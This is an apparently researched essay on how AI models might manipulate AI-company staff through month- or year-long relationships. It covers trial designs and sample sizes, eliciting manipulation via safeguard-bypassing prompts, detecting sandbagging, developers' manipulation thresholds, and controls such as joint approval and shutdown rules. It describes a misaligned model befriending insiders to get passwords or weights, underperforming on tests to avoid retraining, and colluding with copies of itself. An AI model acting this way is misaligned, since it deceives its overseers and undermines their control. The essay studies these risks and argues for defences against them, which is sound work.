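These conversations could be as short as five exchanges, so they did not test a relationship. The researchers name companionship and romance as contexts that future work might study. Most other experiments on AI influence are also short. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises seven representative ones, with up to 76,977 participants, and the longest duration it gives for any of them is 30 minutes. In that study, an AI sabotaged people's work on long documents and raised their error rate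 by 40 percentage points. This is fairly close to the case of an unwitting helper who trusts a bad summary, but the participants had no history with the AI.

Some developers already test for manipulation before release. Google DeepMind (2026) says its studies are the foundation for how it tests its models for harmful manipulation. In November 2025, the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than material not written by AI, but no more effective than earlier models. It also concluded that the model stayed below the alert threshold for the relevant Critical Capability Level (the company's term for a level of ability that calls for extra safeguards). xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation. A reassuring result from a single conversation doesn't show whether an engineer who used the same model for a year would grow loyal to it.

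### Trials lasting weeks

Researchers have long known how to study a relationship with software as it develops. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites an early month-long study by Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard, in which deliberate relationship-building affected how much people liked and trusted a software agent and whether they wanted to continue with it. Mitchell and colleagues list several recent trials, including a three-week trial with a sycophantic AI and a 12-week trial in which researchers tracked intimacy and self-disclosure.

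These trials are the best way to find out what causes attachment, because researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots, as Kirk and colleagues did with different levels of warmth. But the longer a trial lasts, the more people leave. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, 89% of participants finished, while in *Living with AI Companions*, only 37.1% of users returned for a second survey about a year after the first. If people who dislike a chatbot are the most likely to leave, those who stay will look more attached than users in general. Participants may also behave differently because they know researchers will read what they write.

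Companies' own records avoid some of these problems and can reveal rare cases. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, or about a million of its 700 million weekly users. The same share of a trial with 2,028 participants would be about three people, too few to make much difference to the averages. However, the records can't show whether the chatbot caused the attachment, and outside researchers can rarely see them.

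Attachment is also awkward to measure repeatedly, because asking people every week whether they would miss the chatbot may make them think about it more. Researchers could instead have a model estimate attachment from what people write, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are weak approximations unless validated, and that people don't always put their feelings into words. Timing matters too, since ten signs of distress in one conversation may only reflect curiosity about the subject, while one a week for ten weeks may be a worrying pattern.

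The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names several gaps in this research. Researchers have a limited understanding of how AI manipulation works and whether AI is as good at producing false beliefs as true ones. They have little evidence on how long the effects last in realistic conditions, or on how months of socially complex chatbot use affect people's ability to make their own decisions. They also lack an agreed definition of autonomy to measure against. The report mentions a concern that worse human judgement could weaken people's oversight of AI systems, but calls such large-scale effects highly speculative.

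### A mock workplace

A trial could test much more directly whether a relationship makes people break rules. Dassanayake and colleagues outline a suitable task, in which someone at an AI company uses an assistant for work such as debugging code or drawing a conclusion from many documents. The assistant has a secret goal, which it can reach only if the person does something specific, such as revealing a password or running a command that requires special permission. The request has to seem at least slightly suspicious, or the assistant wouldn't need to manipulate anyone, but it can't be so outrageous that nobody would agree. The test can stop as soon as the person complies, so it needn't cause any harm.

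Their outline doesn't include a long relationship, but researchers could add one. They might hire volunteers for a month of part-time remote work at an invented company. On the first day, the volunteers would learn a few security rules, such as never sharing an access code and never sending a file outside the company without a colleague's approval. Every weekday they would spend 15 minutes talking to a partner about the work and anything else on their minds.

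Some volunteers would be paired with an AI assistant that they knew was an AI, others with the same model posing as a human colleague, and the rest with a trained person. The first setup resembles working with an office assistant, and the second resembles dealing with a recruiter who uses a false identity. Comparing these results with those for the human partners would show how much of the problem is specific to AI. If volunteers broke rules just as often for a friendly human partner, the company would mainly need better protection against insiders in general.

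Each of these groups would need a matching group that did the same job alone and met a partner only on the last day. Otherwise, like Gressel and colleagues' seven-day experiment, the trial couldn't show whether the relationship made a difference. Some volunteers could also usefully receive no request, because people skip security steps out of laziness too.

The requests could range from trivial to fairly costly:

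- skip a dull item on a checklist
- open a folder marked for another team
- share the access code
- send out a file without approval, knowing that anyone caught doing so loses half their bonus

The files and codes would be worthless, but the volunteers wouldn't know that. If researchers made all four requests to everyone in this order, they would copy what a patient attacker might do and learn how far each person would go. But someone who has already agreed to three small requests may agree to the fourth to be consistent. To measure how the relationship affects responses to the most serious request, researchers would need separate groups who received only that one.

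Researchers should measure attachment before the model makes its request, so that people's response to the request can't affect their answers. They should also count how many volunteers report the request to the company's security contact. A model that persuades 5% of people is far less useful to an attacker if 30% report it than if nobody does.

### How many people it would take

The number of participants depends mostly on how rare compliance is. Suppose a proportion *p*₁ of newcomers and *p*₂ of long-standing partners comply. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs roughly

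*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

With rates of 5% and 10%, this is 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

| Newcomers who comply | Long-standing partners who comply | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 3% | 4% | 5,300 |
| 0.1% | 4% | 200 |

A modest trial would be enough to detect the most alarming result, in which almost nobody breaks a rule for a stranger but a noticeable minority does so for a familiar AI. It would miss a small increase in something people already do fairly often.

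With six groups and the same dropout rate as in the British trial, researchers would have to recruit about 2,900 people to finish with 430 in each group. The human partners would spend about 2,150 hours in conversation, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. Because each partner would befriend many volunteers, one unusually charming partner could distort the result, so the groups with human partners should be larger.

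Comparing the open and disguised versions of the AI is harder. Suppose a month's acquaintance raises compliance from 5% to 10% when people know their partner is an AI, and from 5% to 15% when they don't. Showing that the second increase is really larger would take about 980 people in each of the four groups.

A developer who wants to show that its model is safe has a different problem. It needs evidence that success is very rare, whatever the cause. As an example of a suitable standard, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no success among *n* people would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 1% when

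*n* = ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603

So about 4,600 people would have to take part in each task without anyone complying. If one person complied, the developer would need about 6,600 people to reach the same conclusion.

A fairly safe model could easily fail this test. If its true success rate were 0.05%, half the limit, it would have about a 10% chance of getting through 4,600 people without a success. Even at 0.01%, the chance would be 63%. A developer that wanted a good chance of passing would need to plan a larger trial that allows a few successes.

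A model that passes a test of this skill could still be dangerous. If it had a 0.1% chance of persuading each employee it approached, it would have a 63% chance of persuading at least one out of 1,000, unless someone reported it first.

If 4,600 people each spent five hours talking to the model over a month, at £13 an hour, their pay would come to about £300,000. This is a lot for a university department but not for a leading AI company. The delay may deter a company more than the cost, since it would have to hold back a finished model for the month of conversation, plus the time needed for recruitment and analysis.

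### Getting the model to do its best

A model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the skill if the test didn't bring out its full ability. Developers usually train models not to manipulate people, so a released version may refuse or make only a feeble attempt. Evaluators use elicitation to bring out what the model can do. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest using a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, training the model further to manipulate, or finding prompts that get around its safeguards.

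Strong elicitation conflicts with protecting volunteers. DeepMind's researchers could give their model more aggressive instructions with simulated participants than they considered acceptable with real ones. An ethics board might also object to a trial in which volunteers spend a month with a companion trained to exploit people's weaknesses. A trial that a board would approve is therefore likely to underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the same model.

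A model sandbags when it deliberately underperforms on a test. A misaligned model that aimed to win over staff later would have a reason to seem socially clumsy during testing, because a high score could lead its developer to retrain or restrict it. By sandbagging, it would also be manipulating its evaluators, and manipulation is the ability they are trying to measure.

Dassanayake and colleagues describe several ways to look for sandbagging, though they caution that none is fully reliable. Evaluators can vary the setting and the signs that the model is being watched, then check whether it does better when it seems to be unobserved. They can also add random noise to the model's weights. Noise normally makes a model gradually worse, so if a small amount improves the score, the model may have been underperforming on purpose. Evaluators can also have the model make several varied attempts, because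 it is hard to fail by the same amount each time.

Each of these checks would need its own groups of volunteers in a month-long trial with people, so it would be more practical to run them on quizzes and simulated users first. If a developer found signs of sandbagging there, it would have good reason to distrust a reassuring result from the human trial.

The mock workplace offers some protection against a model failing on purpose, since a month of ordinary office work looks less like a test than a single strange request does. But a model could still fail deliberately by being slightly boring, and evaluators would struggle to distinguish that from a real lack of charm.

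### Consent and debriefing

Volunteers can't give fully informed consent to this trial without spoiling it. Dassanayake and colleagues note that people are harder to persuade when they know they are in a study of manipulation, and recommend at least hiding the assistant's real goal from participants. Researchers could say at the start that they will withhold some details until the end, and then let volunteers withdraw their data after learning those details.

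A single consent form on the first day isn't enough for a study in which people may reveal far more than they expected. Someone who agreed to chat about spreadsheets could be discussing a divorce by the third week. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, in which researchers keep asking for permission as a study goes on. Researchers could ask every week without mentioning the request that comes later in the study.

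DeepMind's studies debriefed volunteers with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz, which seems reasonable after a short conversation about investment funds. A month-long study should offer more, because volunteers in the disguised group would learn that a friend had never existed, and those who broke a rule might feel ashamed. They should be able to talk to a person about it, and the researchers should explain that they had designed the request to be hard to refuse. Volunteers with an openly artificial partner may need support too, since many people in the British trial chose to say goodbye to theirs.

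### Whether volunteers resemble staff

Volunteers differ from an AI company's staff in ways that push the result in both directions. They have no career to lose and little loyalty to an invented employer, and many will suspect that nothing truly bad can happen in a study, so they would be more willing to break a rule. But a month of paid conversation is a poor substitute for a year with an assistant that has helped someone through real problems at work and at home. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives reasons why manipulation may be harder outside the laboratory, where being wrong has worse consequences and people hear competing views.

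Researchers could narrow the gap between volunteers and real staff by recruiting people who have worked in security-sensitive jobs, or by giving half of the volunteers the security training that real staff receive. If the training made little difference, a company would have less reason to assume that its own staff are safe.

A company could also test its employees directly. Many already send their staff fake phishing emails, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether people trust an AI system too much. In a similar drill, a familiar AI assistant could ask an employee for a small breach of the rules. This would test a real relationship in a real job. But the company would be deceiving its own staff through a tool they depend on, and after the first drill everyone would be on guard. The company would also quickly run out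 of people to test. If 300 employees took part and none complied, the company could be 99% confident only that the true compliance rate was below about 1.5%, which is 15 times the limit that Dassanayake and colleagues suggest.

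## Which thresholds would matter and what crossing them should trigger

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The companies consider a model that crosses one too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. Several frameworks now cover manipulation, but mostly of the public rather than of the people who guard the model.

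### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps this level and calls it exploratory. A model reaches the level when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This wording could cover a relationship that lasts a year. But the company doesn't name the contexts or set a numerical threshold, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a model that wins over one laboratory technician in a thousand has reached the level.

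For a model at this level, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+". The number comes from the think tank RAND's scale of how well a developer protects its model weights, and the plus means extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Examples include a dedicated insider-risk team and background checks for staff with sensitive access. Earlier versions of the framework recommended Level 2, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI.

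Google DeepMind doesn't set a higher security level because it expects harm from manipulation to unfold relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Both reasons make sense for a propaganda campaign, which needs time to change many minds and which journalists can answer in public. They apply less well to the manipulation of insiders. Befriending an insider may take a year, but the insider can then copy a file in minutes, and nobody else hears the conversation in time to object. However, the security level only concerns theft of or tampering with the weights, and someone who stole a model skilled at forming relationships would still need months to befriend anyone with it.

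Google DeepMind classifies the manipulation level as a misuse threshold. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, the framework requires safeguards on its use only for external release. The company also considers baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient against misuse by insiders. So a model that crossed the manipulation threshold could keep talking to Google's own engineers as before, though they are among the people whose trust would be most useful to a misaligned model.

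Misalignment has its own threshold, which does cover risky internal uses. It is a Tracked Capability Level, a lower tier that Google DeepMind introduced in April 2026 for harm that is significant but not severe. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) still had misalignment in a separate section, for illustration only. A model reaches the threshold when its situational awareness and ability to get around basic oversight are strong enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The definition mentions stealth and situational awareness but not influence over staff. Charming an overseer might count as getting around oversight, but according to the GovAI commentary, the definition is vague and it isn't clear which tests would show that a model had reached the threshold.

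### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included a threshold for persuasion, which OpenAI removed in April 2025. A model reached the critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest, which is close to what an attacker would want from an insider.

Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe, with severe meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost without advanced AI, and the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without saying which ones it failed,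 and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would instead rely on rules for how its models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that the need for a response from society doesn't excuse a company from making its own.

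Recruiting insiders fits OpenAI's criteria better than propaganda does. Nobody can take back a stolen model or a leaked pathogen design, and either could plausibly lead to harm on the required scale. Human recruiters already exist, but they can't befriend thousands of people cheaply, and OpenAI considers scale and cost when judging whether a risk is new. Insider recruitment fits the measurability criterion least well, because nobody has yet run a trial to test whether a relationship with an AI makes people break serious rules.

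Parts of the problem still appear among the abilities that OpenAI lists for further research. One is long-range autonomy, which includes successful social engineering when a plan requires it. Another is undermining safeguards, which includes collusion with AI models that oversee the system, but the list doesn't mention collusion with human overseers.

OpenAI (2026) addressed manipulation again in May 2026, in a separate document on how it meets new legal requirements in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. Its examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better against these than testing before release.

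Monitoring is a poor way to catch a false friend, though it is reasonable for catching a propaganda network with thousands of accounts. Moderation tools missed the scripted friendships of romance scams, and OpenAI can't monitor a model that an attacker runs on his own computers. Employees may also have been using the model for months before post-release monitoring begins.

OpenAI's experience with cyberattacks shows how much a threshold can matter. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused work on its Astra model after finding that it might have reached the critical level for cyber ability. The company also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20% more computing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed in September 2026 that the model had reached the critical level and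 needed stronger safeguards. No test of persuasion could have had a similar effect under OpenAI's 2025 framework, which the company said in August it was rewriting.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. None is about persuasion. For misaligned AI, however, Anthropic expects a developer's case for safety to include some combination of four kinds of evidence and controls. One is evidence that its models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. This evidence doesn't show how well a model would do these things if it tried. An honest assistant that staff adore would meet this standard, and staff could then carry their trust over to a later, misaligned version.

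Anthropic is more specific about insiders at the threshold for automated research. It recommends that developers ensure even malicious employees with the most access, including the chief executive, would get little help from AI in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, but it plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. These controls don't depend on motive, so they should work equally well against an employee who acts out of affection for a model.

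Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025 that does cover harmful manipulation and sorts models into tiers by ability. Anthropic describes the framework as a way to meet legal requirements, while the *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out what the company considers best practice.

### The EU code and a Chinese framework

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The four risks that signatories must assess are harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The definition of harmful manipulation includes attempts to influence large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, particularly over several rounds of conversation. An engineer who approves transfers of model weights could reasonably count as such a decision-maker, so this definition comes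 closer to covering the insider problem than Google DeepMind's or OpenAI's.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the code calls for clear, measurable thresholds for each risk a developer identifies. OpenAI's section on manipulation has no such threshold. A template framework from METR (2025) sets tiers and safeguards for manipulation, as it does for the other three risks.

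In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that covers large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. When the laboratory tested recent models, most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none had crossed the red line. Researchers wrote the framework, and developers don't have to adopt it. The Future of Life Institute's comparison names frameworks for five Western developers but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

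### Four possible thresholds

One possible threshold is being **better than a skilled human**. This is easy to explain, but AI has already passed it for some kinds of persuasion. In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, AI systems changed more minds than world-champion debaters did. That doesn't show that the systems are good at recruiting insiders. It is also unclear which human they would have to beat, since a student with six hours of training is much easier to beat than one of the few men whom East Germany accepted as Romeos. This threshold would also miss a mediocre AI recruiter that can talk to 10,000 people at once.

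A company could set a fixed limit on how often people comply with a model's requests, such as the 0.1% per task that Dassanayake and colleagues suggest. Confirming a rate that low takes thousands of volunteers, but companies can compare their results. The rate doesn't account for how serious the request was, how many people the model will talk to or how many of them would report it.

**Success against trained staff** is the most realistic test for an AI company worried about its own model, but the company soon runs out of unsuspecting employees. Even if its staff resisted the model, that wouldn't protect people elsewhere, such as an untrained laboratory technician with a friendly assistant on her phone. An attacker using the model could avoid the organisation that had passed.

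One threshold could be the **cost per recruited person**. Suppose an intelligence service spends £150,000 a year on each of ten officers, who together recruit two agents a year. Each agent costs £750,000. If an AI can befriend someone for £20 and recruits one person in 5,000, each agent costs £100,000, even though the AI fails far more often than the officers do. The threshold would be useful against misuse because it captures this advantage of scale. But a model could cross it after release without changing, because computing got cheaper. It is also a poor guide to the risk from a misaligned model inside its developer, since the model pays nothing to talk to staff. And where only 50 people have the necessary access, a low cost per person helps less because the AI can't make up for its failures by approaching thousands more.

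None of the four separates the effect of a relationship from a model's general persuasiveness, but for a company's own security, the total rate matters more than the cause.

### One success rate, very different risks

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of winning over each employee it tries to befriend, to the point where the employee would break a critical rule for it. If the employees' decisions are independent, the chance that it wins over at least one of *n* people is

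1 − 0.999ⁿ

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning over each employee, independently of the others, it has a 95% chance of winning over at least one person in a company with 3,000 staff. If only 50 of them have critical access, the chance that it wins over at least one of those 50 is 4.9%. If the critical act needs two of the 50 to cooperate, the chance falls to 0.12%, although the model is equally persuasive in all three cases.

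The assumption of independence is doubtful because all the staff talk to the same model. If the model finds an argument that works on one engineer, it can use it on her colleagues, who have similar jobs and similar worries. An update could also make the model more persuasive to everyone on the same day.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has found an approach that works on one person in ten, and a 99% chance that it has found nothing that works on anyone. Each employee's overall risk is still 0.1% (0.01 × 0.1), but the other results change.

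| Whom the model wins over | Independent decisions | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 3,000 staff | 95% | 1.0% |
| At least one of 50 with critical access | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| At least two of those 50 | 0.12% | 0.97% |
| Both of two particular people | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

In this example, a shared weakness makes a single betrayal less likely, because the model usually fails with everyone, but it makes two betrayals about eight times as likely. Once the model has won over one of the 50, the chance that it has won over another is 2.4% if their decisions are independent and 97% if they share the weakness. With a shared weakness, requiring a second signature would add almost no protection unless the company chose the second person carefully.

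Real staff presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. They could also influence one another, since an employee who admires a model may persuade a friend at work.

Access rules also determine how persuasive a model can safely be. Suppose a company will accept at most a 1% chance that the model wins over enough people to carry out a critical act. If any of the 3,000 staff could do it alone, the model's success rate per person would have to be below about one in 300,000. If only 50 could do it alone, the limit would be one in 5,000. If the act required any two of those 50, and their decisions were independent, the limit would be about one in 330. These limits differ by a factor of about 900, so a threshold for the model means little without a description of who can carry out critical acts and how many of them it takes.

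If the 0.1% chance is per year and each year is independent, the 4.9% risk for the 50 people grows to 39% over ten years.

### Less warmth by default

Once a model crossed a threshold, its developer could make it less relationship-seeking by default, starting with the version used by the developer's own staff. A work assistant can be polite without saying it missed someone over the weekend. In the trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, a colder manner reduced attachment with almost no loss of helpfulness, so a colder assistant might lose little of its value at work.

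However, lower attachment might not reduce compliance. A cool, competent assistant might still talk an engineer into skipping a security step, and might even be more persuasive than a warm one, as in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

The topic of conversation may matter more than the assistant's manner, as it did for reliance in the British trial. A company could give staff a separate assistant for personal matters, with no access to work systems and no memory shared with the work assistant. The work assistant would then have no information about the engineer's divorce when it requests a permission. This separation would be less useful if both assistants were copies of one misaligned model and found a way to communicate, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

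### Two people for critical acts

Requiring several people to approve an action does more to limit the damage from one loyal employee, whatever the source of her loyalty. OpenAI already lists this kind of approval among its protections for unreleased model weights. Google DeepMind recommends measures to prevent anyone from getting access alone, but only at a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, not at its manipulation threshold. It would make sense to require these measures at both.

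The calculation above suggests how the second approval should work. The company, not the person making the request, should choose the second approver, ideally at random. The approver should read the original documents instead of the model's summary and check the request without the model's help. A different developer's model could assist, though it might have similar weaknesses. For the most serious acts, the company could add a day's delay, which would give a hesitant employee time to talk to someone else.

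Shutdown needs the opposite rule. A single authorised person should be able to pause the model, and restarting it should require two. If two particular people had to agree to a shutdown, the model could stay on by winning the loyalty of just one of them. The one-person rule will cause occasional unnecessary pauses, but these are usually much easier to undo than a leak of the weights.

Joint approval doesn't help when the whole team is fond of the model and openly decides to give it more freedom. For such decisions, a company could bring in reviewers who haven't worked with the model. Anthropic already bars outside reviewers of its risk reports from having family ties, romantic relationships or shared homes with anyone at the company. A similar rule could exclude someone who has spent a year confiding in the model under review.

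### AI contact in insider-risk programmes

American government employees with security clearances must report continuing relationships with foreign nationals that involve affection or personal obligation. Many people now have a similar bond with software, and an insider-risk programme that covers only relationships with people would miss it.

It would be better to ask staff to report suspicious requests than every friendly conversation with an AI, because reporting every conversation would produce a huge number of useless reports. Training could teach people to notice when an assistant, or an online friend they have never met, asks them to keep something secret, get around a rule or argue for an AI's freedom. Staff should be able to report such a request without punishment, even if they have already agreed to it, because an employee who fears losing her job over a small favour is easier to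 blackmail into a large one.

The company should also look at the model's side of the conversation. Searching for an assistant that asks many people for access is less intrusive than searching for employees who seem lonely, and more likely to find the cause. But workplace systems will not detect a companion app on an employee's own phone.

### Limits on posing as a human

A model that has crossed a threshold for manipulation should refuse to pass itself off as a human friend, even when a customer instructs it to. None of the models in Gressel and colleagues' tests refused. A developer could make exceptions for fiction and approved research. A company could label every internal message from an AI agent, and staff could confirm unusual requests from a colleague in person or by calling a known number.

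Since January 2026, California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has required operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires such a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Both laws also require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

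These laws bear on insider risk only indirectly. They make it harder for a legitimate companion service to deceive users about what they are talking to, and a developer that sells to such services has a reason to build honesty into its models. But both laws exempt tools that businesses use only for internal work, including the assistant an engineer talks to all day, and a foreign intelligence service wouldn't comply with them.

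Kleinert and colleagues found that people can still grow closer to a partner they know is an AI, so a reminder every three hours that they are talking to an AI may do little for most users. The reminder would be more useful to someone whose "friend" had claimed to be a person, but an attacker making that claim would leave it out.

### What the safeguards would cost

Joint approval takes little staff time if few people have critical access. If 50 people each make 20 critical requests a year, and a colleague spends half an hour checking each one, the checks take 500 hours a year, well under one full-time job. Applied to all 3,000 staff, the same rule would take 30,000 hours, or about 17 full-time jobs, and tired reviewers would start to approve requests without reading them. A company should therefore reduce the number of people with access before it adds signatures. Checking the 50 people's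 requests would take so little time that it hardly seems worth waiting for a model to cross a threshold.

Making an assistant less warm could harm users more. Someone who uses a general assistant to get through a bad night may find it useless without that warmth, and a nervous student may give up on a tutor that never encourages him. A developer could limit this harm by making the change only for staff and for customers in sensitive jobs, though it often won't know who those customers are. Employees may also respond to a cold assistant at work by confiding in a warm one elsewhere, where their employer can't see its requests.

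It is also unclear how much one developer's restraint would achieve. A recruiter can switch to a rival's model or run one himself, so a single company can do little about misuse. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider this when deciding whether a release adds much risk. The same reasoning doesn't apply to misalignment inside a company, where staff talk mostly to the company's own model, which may have access to its systems. A less warm assistant and stricter approvals would reduce that risk whatever competitors did.

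### Suspicion of staff who care about AI welfare

If a company fears disloyal staff and screens employees for sympathy with its models, it could flag mostly people whom no model has won over. Suppose a model has won over 3 of 3,000 employees, and a questionnaire about attitudes to AI identifies 90% of such people but also flags 10% of everyone else. It would flag about 302 people, fewer than 3 of whom the model had won over. Many of the other 300 would simply have thought about whether AI systems can suffer.

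The screening would harm those people, some of whom might be right about the models. It would also lead staff to hide their views, and the few with real plans would have the strongest reason to lie.

Rules about actions, such as joint approval, avoid most of this. Anthropic already lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and says it protects them from retaliation. A company could offer a similar channel for concerns about AI welfare and keep it separate from the insider-risk team. It could also commit to storing the weights of retired models instead of deleting them. An employee who believed a model could suffer would then have less reason to think only she could save it.
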